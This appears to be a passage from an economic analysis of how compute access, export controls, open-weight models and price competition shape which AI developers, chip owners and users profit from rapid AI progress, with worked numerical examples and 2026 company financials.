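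Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to repeat the training and experiments behind it, but still needs chips to run it. Suppose the leader has 5 gigawatts of chips and the follower has 200 megawatts of equally good ones. If both use the same model, the leader can run 25 times as many copies. If the leader puts 10,000 agents on a problem, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes, the follower can put 400 on it with the same share of its chips. The follower may reach the same answer, but the search would take 25 times as long if the work divides evenly.

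### The access effect and the performance effect

Compute also gets cheaper, and newer algorithms need less of it for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends into one measure, the performance a given amount of money buys. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

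As costs fall, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the *access effect*), and each developer, including those already ahead, gets more performance for the same money (the *performance effect*). The developers with the most compute therefore reach new levels first, even as earlier levels become more widely available.

The table gives the effective compute of two hypothetical developers, one with 1 unit of compute and the other with 100, as efficiency improves tenfold for both. Effective compute is the number of units multiplied by the efficiency of the software and chips.

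| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 100 |
| After one tenfold improvement | 10 | 1,000 |
| After a second | 100 | 10,000 |

If a model that writes reliable code takes 10 effective units to build, the large developer can build it at the start and the small one can after the first improvement. If a model that designs a new drug takes 500, the large developer can build it after the first improvement, but the small one still can't after the second. The ratio between the two developers' effective units stays the same. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, 6.5 index points for each factor of 2.7, both gain 15 points with every improvement and stay 30 points apart.

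The small developer needs a hundredfold improvement in efficiency to reach the large one's starting level. If efficiency triples each year, this takes a little over four years. If efficiency doubled every month, it would take less than seven months. A fast takeoff would therefore shorten the delay caused by a shortage of chips, provided that the follower gets the better software on the same day as the leader. If the leader keeps the software to itself, the follower gets none of these efficiency gains.

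Pilz and colleagues then consider what happens if spending rises. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Smaller developers can't increase their budgets that fast, so the large developer's hundredfold advantage would grow.

A ceiling on an ability has the opposite effect. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. If an ability stops improving at 1,000 effective units, the large developer gets there after one improvement and the small one after three, and their models are then equally good at it. The large developer can still run more copies. In a contest such as automated trading, even a very small advantage may also keep it winning, because the benefit comes from being better than the opponent.

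In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The training compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, but the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

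Good software mattered much more below the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers got as much from their compute as others would have from 61 times as much. A follower with skilled engineers and few chips can make very good small models, but the study suggests it is unlikely to lead. The data end before most of the progress in reasoning models and agents. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, which probably misses much of the compute developers now use for reinforcement learning.

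### The case that small models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will bring small and large models together, even if large developers keep increasing their spending faster than everyone else. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Loss falls with effective compute *C* according to

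*L*(*C*) = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *L*₀,

where *A* is a constant, α is about 0.155, and *L*₀ is a floor that no model can get below.

With this α, a hundredfold advantage in compute only halves the part of the loss above the floor. If that part is 1 for the large developer in the earlier example and 2 for the small one, a tenfold improvement in efficiency cuts both by 30%, to 0.7 and 1.4. The difference between them also falls by 30%, and after enough improvements hardly any of it remains.

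The paper's own example is harder on the small developer, because its budget stays at $1,000 while the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year. Chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold a year for both. The difference in loss first grows and then peaks after

ln[ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ) / ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)] / (α ln *g*ᵢ)

years, where *g*ₕ, *g*ₐ and *g*ᵢ are the yearly growth factors for chips, algorithms and investment. With these numbers, the peak comes after about 3.3 years. The difference then shrinks for good, although the leader's spending advantage keeps growing.

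Someone who only wants to run a model catches up sooner. The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year in the estimate the paper uses, so a fixed budget soon pays for the best model, provided its developer sells it or publishes its weights. The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Cheap models have converged on the best ones in test scores, but among models of a fixed size the gap seems constant or growing.

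The argument fails if the difference in loss is the wrong thing to measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper, examines this problem. It proves that small and large developers converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, they converge only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

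The same two models can converge in how often they finish a job of a given length, but not in how long a job they can do. Suppose the large developer's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the small developer's on 2%, which is roughly what a hundredfold difference in compute implies. As in the earlier example of compounding errors, they finish a 100-step job 37% and 13% of the time. If both error rates fall to a tenth, the success rates rise to 90% and 82%, so the small developer has nearly caught up on that job. But on a 1,000-step job, the rates are again about 37% and 13%. Both before and after the improvement, the large developer's model can do jobs about twice as long at the same success rate.

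Which measure matters depends on the user. Any cheap phone can now run a chess program that beats the human world champion, so someone who wants to beat human players doesn't need a supercomputer, but someone who wants to beat other chess programs may need one. Automated AI research is probably more like playing against other programs, because models still need help with longer tasks and a laboratory competes against others that also use AI.

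Convergence also depends on followers getting the same algorithmic improvements as the leader. If the leader in the paper's example kept all its improvements secret and the follower found none of its own, only cheaper chips would help the follower. The difference in loss would then peak after 5.8 years instead of 3.3, and the peak would be 2.7 times as large. The difference would eventually shrink, but by only about 5% a year. Strong RSI conducted in secret would create this situation.

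Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their argument. They attribute convergence to all models imitating the same body of human text, from which they can learn only so much. But models can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain through reinforcement learning and AI-generated data. Gundlach and colleagues were uncertain whether their conclusion would hold for models trained this way, and developers have since come to rely heavily on both methods.

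### Can researchers replace chips?

A follower short of chips might make up for it with more or better research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how far that is possible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on staff numbers, pay, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

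The method measures how much more compute companies bought per employee as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. The size of that response gives the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, the percentage rise in compute per researcher when the relative price of researchers rises by 1%. If σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. If it is near 0, research needs both in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

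They estimated σ in two ways, with opposite results. When they counted all research compute alike, they found σ = 2.58, which means researchers can substitute for chips quite easily. They then assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the best current model, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. This gave σ = −0.10, which is not statistically different from 0. If σ is 0, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

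An example shows how much this matters to a follower. Let the leader have 1 unit of research compute *K* and 1 unit of research labour *L*, and weight them equally:

Research output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose the leader's output is 1 and a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58, the follower can match the leader with 2.5 times as much labour. If σ is 0, the follower's output stays at 0.1 however many researchers it adds.

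The optimistic case is weaker once AI does the research, because AI researchers also need chips. A follower with the same model and a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many AI researchers. To get 2.5 times the leader's research labour, it would have to get 25 times as much work out of each chip. It could reach that level without such a gain only while human researchers still do much of the work.

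The estimates also imply different takeoffs. If σ is above 1, better software could speed up research with the existing stock of chips, as long as improvements don't become harder to find too quickly. A follower that copied the software could do the same at a smaller scale. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits everyone's progress, and software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if improvements became *easier* to find as software got better, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. With σ below 1, then, no developer would gain a decisive lead through software alone, but the one with the most chips would keep its advantage.

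Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, and they warn that this could make the estimate near 0 badly wrong. The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated chip prices differently.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper way would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

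Much may depend on how well small experiments predict the results of full-sized training runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is enough, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. AI that made such predictions more reliable would help followers with few chips most. But small experiments can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text. The rule was wrong for large models, partly because they had derived it from small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it made training about 3.7 times more efficient at the scale of 2023. A follower that can run only small experiments is more likely to make this kind of mistake and less likely to notice it.

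### Who has the chips

Cloud companies own most AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers rent the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The leading developers' share of compute is rising quickly. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and will each have more than 5 by the end of it. They are taking about 30% of the compute added this year, and contracts already signed would give them 40 to 50% of next year's. They can outbid other buyers because they earn more from each megawatt than anyone else. Even companies with their own models sell them compute. For example, Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents part of its capacity to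 Anthropic and Google.

The prediction in the podcast's title, that the two companies will have most of the world's compute by 2028, is less certain. The podcast discusses it alongside a figure of 100 gigawatts between them by the end of that year. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 50 gigawatts in 2027 and 70 in 2028. On these figures, the two companies would have 30 to 38 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and need 62 to 70 of the 70 gigawatts added in 2028 to reach 100. He calls the goal very aggressive and thinks buying even 70 to 80% of new compute would push its price from $10–15 million per megawatt to $25–50 million. Regulation or a pause in releases could also reduce what they can afford. They could still control most of the world's usable compute with fewer than 100 gigawatts, because newer chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

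If the trend continues, other developers will find it harder to rent the chips they need to use a copied breakthrough. The leading laboratories' customers may also get less compute. Dylan Patel thinks these laboratories now use about 40% of their compute for inference, and he expects this share to fall as they put more into research.

China gets less than 10% of the world's new AI compute, down from 30 to 35% in 2022. American export controls explain part of the fall. Dylan Patel says another reason is that American investors are more willing than Chinese investors to fund start-ups.

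So far, the compute shortage has held Chinese developers back less than one might expect. Kimi K3 was 5 index points behind Fable 5. If total compute alone determined how good a model is, a laboratory with 25 times less would be about 21 points behind, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Distillation and shared ideas partly explain why the gap is smaller. Another reason is that a score depends on the final training run, which uses only a small share of the leader's chips. The shortage does limit how many experiments a laboratory can do and how many agents it can run, and automated research depends most on these.

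### Export controls and smuggling

American controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve this advantage, but companies have found ways around them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is at least half of the capacity China would add in all of 2026 by Dylan Patel's figures, and more than seven times what a typical leading Chinese laboratory has.

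Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which China is allowed to buy. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI equipment. The researchers put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

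Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that the rule stops Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Days later, the department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, and on six other firms in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

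Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under the permissive policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies. Under the strict one, it enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
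|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement of export controls makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030, the speed of China's own production matters at least as much. Strict controls with fast Chinese production leave the same fivefold gap as permissive controls with slow production. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between strict and permissive, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

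The value of the controls therefore depends on when a takeoff happens and how long it lasts. Fogelson and colleagues add that controls can preserve a lasting gap in abilities that have no ceiling, but only delay a rival in those that do. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls expect full RSI within a short period in which the American lead in compute would be decisive. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others see RSI as ordinary progress, and argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. Dylan Patel thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, though mostly with domestic chips that would provide as much compute as about 20 gigawatts of American ones. Those chips would arrive too late to matter in a takeoff that ended by 2028, but they could matter in one that continued into the 2030s.

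## Whether competition removes the profits of model developers

Having the most chips doesn't guarantee a developer a profit. If several developers sell AI of the same quality, customers can choose the cheapest, and most of the benefit of each advance goes to the people who use it. According to one argument, recursive self-improvement would lead to this kind of competition, and companies could build artificial general intelligence and earn almost nothing from it.

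### The zero-profit argument

The argument starts with how far today's compilers, training code and statistical methods are from the best possible. Once AI does the research, each developer's AI will keep finding improvements until few are left. The developers' designs may differ, but they will perform about equally well on the same chips and data, wherever each developer started.

Developers also use much the same chips and data, since they buy from a few hardware suppliers and train on mostly public text. With equal software, hardware and data, they end up with equally good models. Specialising does not protect a developer from competition, because any other developer with a general AI can have it build the specialised model too.

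Customers then choose on price. The cost of serving them depends on chips, the software that runs the model, buildings and electricity. AI writes the software, and every developer can move its data centres to wherever power is cheap, so no developer keeps a cost advantage for long and the price falls to cost. Like water supply and farming, AI can be indispensable without being very profitable.

The argument has some exceptions. A developer that gets there first might have a monopoly for three to six months and could plausibly earn about $500 billion from it, roughly OpenAI's valuation in late 2025. That might also be long enough to win military or political dominance, which could bring monopoly profits for centuries. Developers also have data that others lack, such as records of how people use ChatGPT. The profit would then come from the data, not the AI, much as Bloomberg profits by selling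 data to hedge funds that compete fiercely.

The $500 billion looks high for a six-month monopoly. To make that much, a developer with 5 gigawatts of chips would have to earn $200 million a year from each megawatt, even if it used every chip to serve customers and none for research. That is twice the highest figure for current revenue mentioned on the Dwarkesh Podcast, $100 million a megawatt.

A bigger weakness is that the argument applies only after research has run out of improvements. Until then, a leader that stays three months ahead has a new three-month monopoly with every generation. In the earlier example of monthly doubling with a ceiling, the leader was more than ten times ahead for about nine months before the follower drew level. The argument also assumes that developers sell access to their AI. A developer could instead keep its AI to itself and use it to trade shares or design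 drugs, which would avoid a price war over access.

### When the price falls to cost, and when it doesn't

Suppose two developers sell the same model, each spends $2 to serve a million tokens, and both charge $10. If one cuts its price to $9.90, it takes every customer. The other then does better by charging $9.80, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $2. Customers can switch easily. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) presents a theoretical model of providers with identical tools, in which a customer with several subscriptions can send all its work to the provider with the lowest usage price.

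The price falls this far only if each developer has enough chips to serve the whole market. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this standard case with one in which sellers have limited capacity. With limited capacity, the price can stay above cost if sellers use all their capacity.

For example, suppose customers would buy 100 trillion tokens a month at $2 per million and 60 trillion at $10, with demand falling linearly as the price rises. If two developers can each serve only 30 trillion, the price settles at $10. A developer with no spare chips can't gain sales by cutting its price, and if it raised its price, it would lose more from lower sales than it gained on each token. Both developers keep $8 of every $10, although their products are identical.

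Research costs also limit how many developers can compete. If the price only covers the cost of serving a model, nothing is left to pay for the next one, so some developers have to leave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts to sell it all. If products are identical, demand is a straight line and a single developer would earn $100 billion a year before research costs, then two developers would earn $44 billion each, three would earn $25 billion each and four would earn $16 billion each. Three developers can therefore survive if staying at the frontier costs each of them $20 billion a year, but only two can if it costs $40 billion.

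Self-improvement could raise or lower the number of developers the market can support. AI that does research cheaply would lower the cost of staying in the market. But if developers respond by running ever more agents and experiments to stay ahead, that cost rises and fewer of them survive.

Open-weight models make it harder for developers to recover research costs, because other companies can host them without having paid to train them. A developer may still have other reasons to give its model away. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because it mainly wants to sell more chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

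### What open models do to the margin on a megawatt

Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a megawatt of AI compute costs about $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned $50 million or more from one. At those figures, prices could fall a long way and still cover the cost of compute. OpenAI once lost money on every answer from GPT-4, but the profit from serving customers now pays for much of the leading developers' research.

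A hypothetical developer has 100 megawatts at $12.5 million each, or $1.25 billion in total. It uses 40% of them to serve customers, the share Patel gives for the leading laboratories, and the rest for research and training.

| Yearly revenue per megawatt serving customers | Gross margin on serving | Left after paying for all 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 75% | $750 million |
| $31.25 million | 60% | 0 |
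| $20 million | 37.5% | −$450 million |
| $12.5 million | 0% | −$750 million |

A company that only hosts open models can stay in business as long as its revenue per megawatt is above the $12.5 million in the last row. Patel says almost anyone can rent chips, download Kimi's weights, offer the model on the marketplace OpenRouter and take in more than the chips cost. As more hosts do this, they push revenue per megawatt towards that level. But once revenue falls below $31.25 million per megawatt, the developer can't pay for its present level of research, even though it still makes a large margin on every answer it sells.

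Hosts can only push down the price of work that open models do well. If half of the developer's 40 megawatts does work that no open model can match and earns $50 million per megawatt, revenue from the other half can fall to $12.5 million before the developer runs out of money for research. A developer can therefore survive cheap competition by selling its lead of a few months over open models to enough customers who need it.

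New hosts also need chips, and if chips are scarce, competition for them will raise the rent. If the rent rose to $25 million a megawatt, hosts would have to charge at least that much to cover it, which would keep prices up. But the developer's 100 megawatts would then cost $2.5 billion, more than the $2 billion it earns in the best row of the table. Scarce chips therefore protect a developer's profits only if it has already contracted for them at the old rent.

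### What the developers earned in 2026

Anthropic's accounts show a very high margin on serving customers. According to its first filing for a share sale, it had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving the tokens it sold (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That leaves a gross margin of about 85%, which is higher than Patel's figures imply. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, took this margin as an answer to doubters.

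But serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for those six months, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added its third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% and that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises OpenAI's figures, which come from documents for investors.

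| | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.2 billion | about $2.5 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |

The adjusted figures make both companies' results look better by leaving out stock-based pay. OpenAI's stock-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's figures also leave out $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. The two companies count revenue differently too. Anthropic includes the full value of its sales through cloud partners, while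 OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Price competition explains only a small part of these results. Anthropic told investors that price cuts that came with new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices offset about a tenth of the growth from higher usage. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively, and its revenue grew by almost half. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to demand for newer models and business products.

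Anthropic's main problem was the cost of chips. It spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48% (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). About half of the $9.9 billion bill was for short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. The filing doesn't give the price difference, but if short-term compute cost twice as much, Anthropic paid about $2.5 billion extra that quarter, as much as its adjusted profit.

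So far, the accounts don't support the zero-profit argument. The developers earn a large margin on what they sell, and their overall profits are small or negative because they spend so much on research and new capacity. But Anthropic would be vulnerable in a price war. At the same level of usage, a 15% fall in its average price would have eliminated its adjusted profit for the third quarter.

Anthropic's contracts would make such a price war worse. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of this regardless of how much customers use, while many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Once a developer has to pay for chips either way, serving one more customer costs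 it almost nothing. If demand fell short of capacity, developers might therefore sell a megawatt's worth of computing for far less than the $10–15 million a year it costs them, unless they had better uses for the chips in research.

### What open-weight models charge

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by the economist Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank, compares prices after Kimi K3's release in July. It lists what developers charge for output and what it cost to run each model through the same set of tests.

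| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |

Kimi K3's output price is half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests with it cost only 29% less. It uses about twice as many tokens as the typical model to reach an answer, and it was the slowest model in the comparison. The price gap was much larger in January 2025, when DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's output and OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview's. Open models aren't necessarily cheaper, since the closed Grok 4.5 cost less to test than either open model in the comparison.

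Limited capacity probably helps explain why Kimi K3 wasn't cheaper. Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded what it could serve, and a seller with no spare chips gains nothing by cutting its price. Other companies can host the weights, but they have to find chips too.

Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to hurt its closest substitutes most. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, fell 35%, and shares in MiniMax fell 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet publicly traded, fell 5% and 2%. Taboga concludes that open models redistribute profits within the industry rather than eliminating them, because the large companies have serving capacity, customers and other assets that a rival can't get by downloading a model. The evidence is only suggestive, since semiconductor stocks were already falling and the conflict between the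 United States and Iran had flared up again in the same days.

Buyers don't yet treat models as interchangeable. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. Closed models had high prices and high usage, while open models did a large volume of low-priced work. If demand responded this weakly to price, a developer that cut its price by 10% would lose more than 9% of its revenue. But the study compares models of different quality, and people may use the expensive ones because they are better. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if two models were equally good, as the zero-profit argument assumes.

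Cheap models appear to be getting more use. By August, Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But the figures are nearly five months apart in a fast-growing market, and a token of routine work brings in much less revenue than a token from the best model.

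### Who gets the money that developers lose

When developers' margins fall, the gains may go to chip owners rather than customers. If chips are scarce, their owners can raise the rent until it takes most of what a model earns. SpaceX sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million a megawatt, according to Dylan Patel, and expected to recover its investment in about a year. Meta could do the same, because it also builds data centres before it has found tenants. But Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million a megawatt at the end of 2027, because most builders need a customer under contract before they can borrow.

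Chip owners may have to pass part of this gain to their suppliers. If a data centre earns several times its cost, Nvidia can charge more for its chips, and memory makers can charge Nvidia more for theirs. Patel says that memory companies earned nothing on their AI products in 2023 but now capture far more of the value than TSMC, which makes most advanced chips and raises its prices slowly.

High profits also attract new supply. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated that $6 billion of investment in chip factories can produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt could bring in $100 billion a year. The first year's chips would be in use for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a five-year total of $1.5 trillion. Dylan Patel replied that many other firms in the supply chain need paying, and that suppliers of parts such as the mirrors in chip-making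 machines respond slowly.

Takeoff speed therefore affects who gets the money. New chip factories take years to build, so if AI advanced enormously within one year, the owners of existing chips could charge high prices because chips would be scarce. Over a longer takeoff, more factories would bring chip prices down. The scarcest inputs might then be electricity and land with a good power connection, and their owners would take a larger share. Local limits on data centres would increase that share further, and Dylan Patel expects such limits in several US states to raise costs.

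He thinks users get most of the value for now. He believes Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast, makes much more money from the models than Anthropic makes in profit from selling them. He says the same of Meta, which uses Claude to improve its advertising. Both examples are his impressions rather than measurements. A user's gain may not last either. If a company and all its competitors use the same model to cut costs, they will have to lower their prices, and the benefit will pass to their customers.

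### Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent

History suggests that innovators usually keep very little of the gains from their innovations. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in American nonfarm business after the Second World War. Consumers received almost all the rest through lower prices.

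*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) counts as innovation profit only what exceeds the normal risk-adjusted return on investment. A company that spends $10 billion on research and earns an ordinary return on it makes no innovation profit. Anthropic's 85% gross margin is therefore not comparable with the 2.2%, because the company still has to pay for research out of that margin.

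The estimate combines how much innovators keep at first with how quickly they lose it. Nordhaus found that they initially keep about 7% of the savings from an innovation. He assumed that rivals then erode this at a rate of 20% a year, so after five years the innovator keeps 2.6%. If costs fall steadily, the innovators' profit margin over cost settles at

α*h* / (λ − *h*),

where α is the share of the savings they keep at first, *h* is the yearly rate at which costs fall, and λ is the rate at which the profits erode.

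| | *h* | λ | α | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industry | 2% | 20% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Progress five times faster | 10% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Progress and imitation both five times faster | 10% | 100% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Innovator keeps half at first | 2% | 20% | 50% | 5.6% |

Faster progress alone raises the margin about ninefold, but the margin doesn't change if imitation speeds up just as much. How much of the value the leader keeps therefore depends on whether followers accelerate with it, as does the size of its technical lead.

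AI developers might do much better than the average innovator. A car maker can learn from a rival's car by taking it apart, but a developer that rents out its model never hands over the weights and can keep its research methods secret, which would raise α. A developer could also use its AI to enter other industries and keep the savings there, instead of selling the AI to the companies already in them. And the total gains could be so large that even a small share would be worth a lot. If AI were worth $20 trillion a year to the world, 2.2% of that would be $440 billion a year.

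However, AI developers lose their advantage much faster than 20% a year. Suppose costs fall ninefold a year, and innovators lose 63% of their profits on each advance within four months. Then *h* is 2.2 and λ is 3, and with α at 7% the margin is 19%. If the same loss took seven months, λ would be only 1.7. Costs would then fall faster than rivals could erode the profits, and the formula would set no upper limit on the margin. In practice, customers' willingness to pay would limit it. A difference of three months in how quickly followers catch up could decide whether developers earn modest or extraordinary profits.

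The 2.2% is also an average that hides wide variation. Nordhaus mentions drug companies, which appear to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, and farming, where productivity has grown very fast without making farmers or equipment makers especially profitable. He also assumed the 20% rate based on other research rather than estimating it himself.

Investors have overestimated companies' share of productivity gains before. In an example Nordhaus gives, much faster productivity growth would have raised the value of "new economy" companies by $6 trillion if their owners could keep 90% of the gains. The companies' value did rise by nearly that much between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense only if owners could keep about forty times the usual share.

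### Cheap access with few developers

Prices can be low even with few developers. In the Cournot example, raising research costs from $20 billion to $40 billion a year reduced the number of developers from three to two, but the remaining two still had to compete for customers. The price of a given level of AI could keep falling every year while the same two companies built every new frontier model.

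Competition can make development more concentrated. When prices fall, the developers with the smallest margins run out of research money first. The fall in Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices suggests that investors expected Kimi K3 to harm developers like these more than the American leaders. If such companies stopped training large models and hosted other developers' models instead, customers would hardly notice, but fewer organisations would be able to build the next generation. A government or chip maker could prevent this by funding open models at a loss.

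Competition also affects only models that are on sale. Even if hosts cut the price of last year's best model to the cost of electricity and chips, the developer of a newer model could still withhold it from sale.

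## How products, distribution and adoption decide who benefits

Before customers can use a new model, they need software built around it, a way to give it access to their records, someone to answer for its mistakes and, in some fields, a regulator's permission. The strongest argument that ordinary businesses would survive a fast takeoff is that these things take years to put in place and companies other than the leading developers already have most of them.

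### Teece's account of who profits

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, tried to explain why innovators often earn little from an innovation while customers and imitators do well. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to the owners of *complementary assets*, the other things a seller needs to earn money from the invention.

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a later version of the paper, describes what happened with the CAT scanner. EMI, a British electronics and music company, invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals had never used such a sophisticated machine, and EMI could not give them the training and servicing they needed. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment. General Electric began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976, and by 1978 Technicare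 had overtaken EMI. EMI had to sell itself to a rescuer in 1979, the same year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

How much of the profit from an innovation the innovator keeps depends partly on what Teece calls the *appropriability regime*, meaning how well the law and the nature of the technology protect the innovation from copying. The regime is tight for Coca-Cola's formula, which is still secret, and loose for the simplex algorithm, a method of solving optimisation problems that anyone can use after reading about it.

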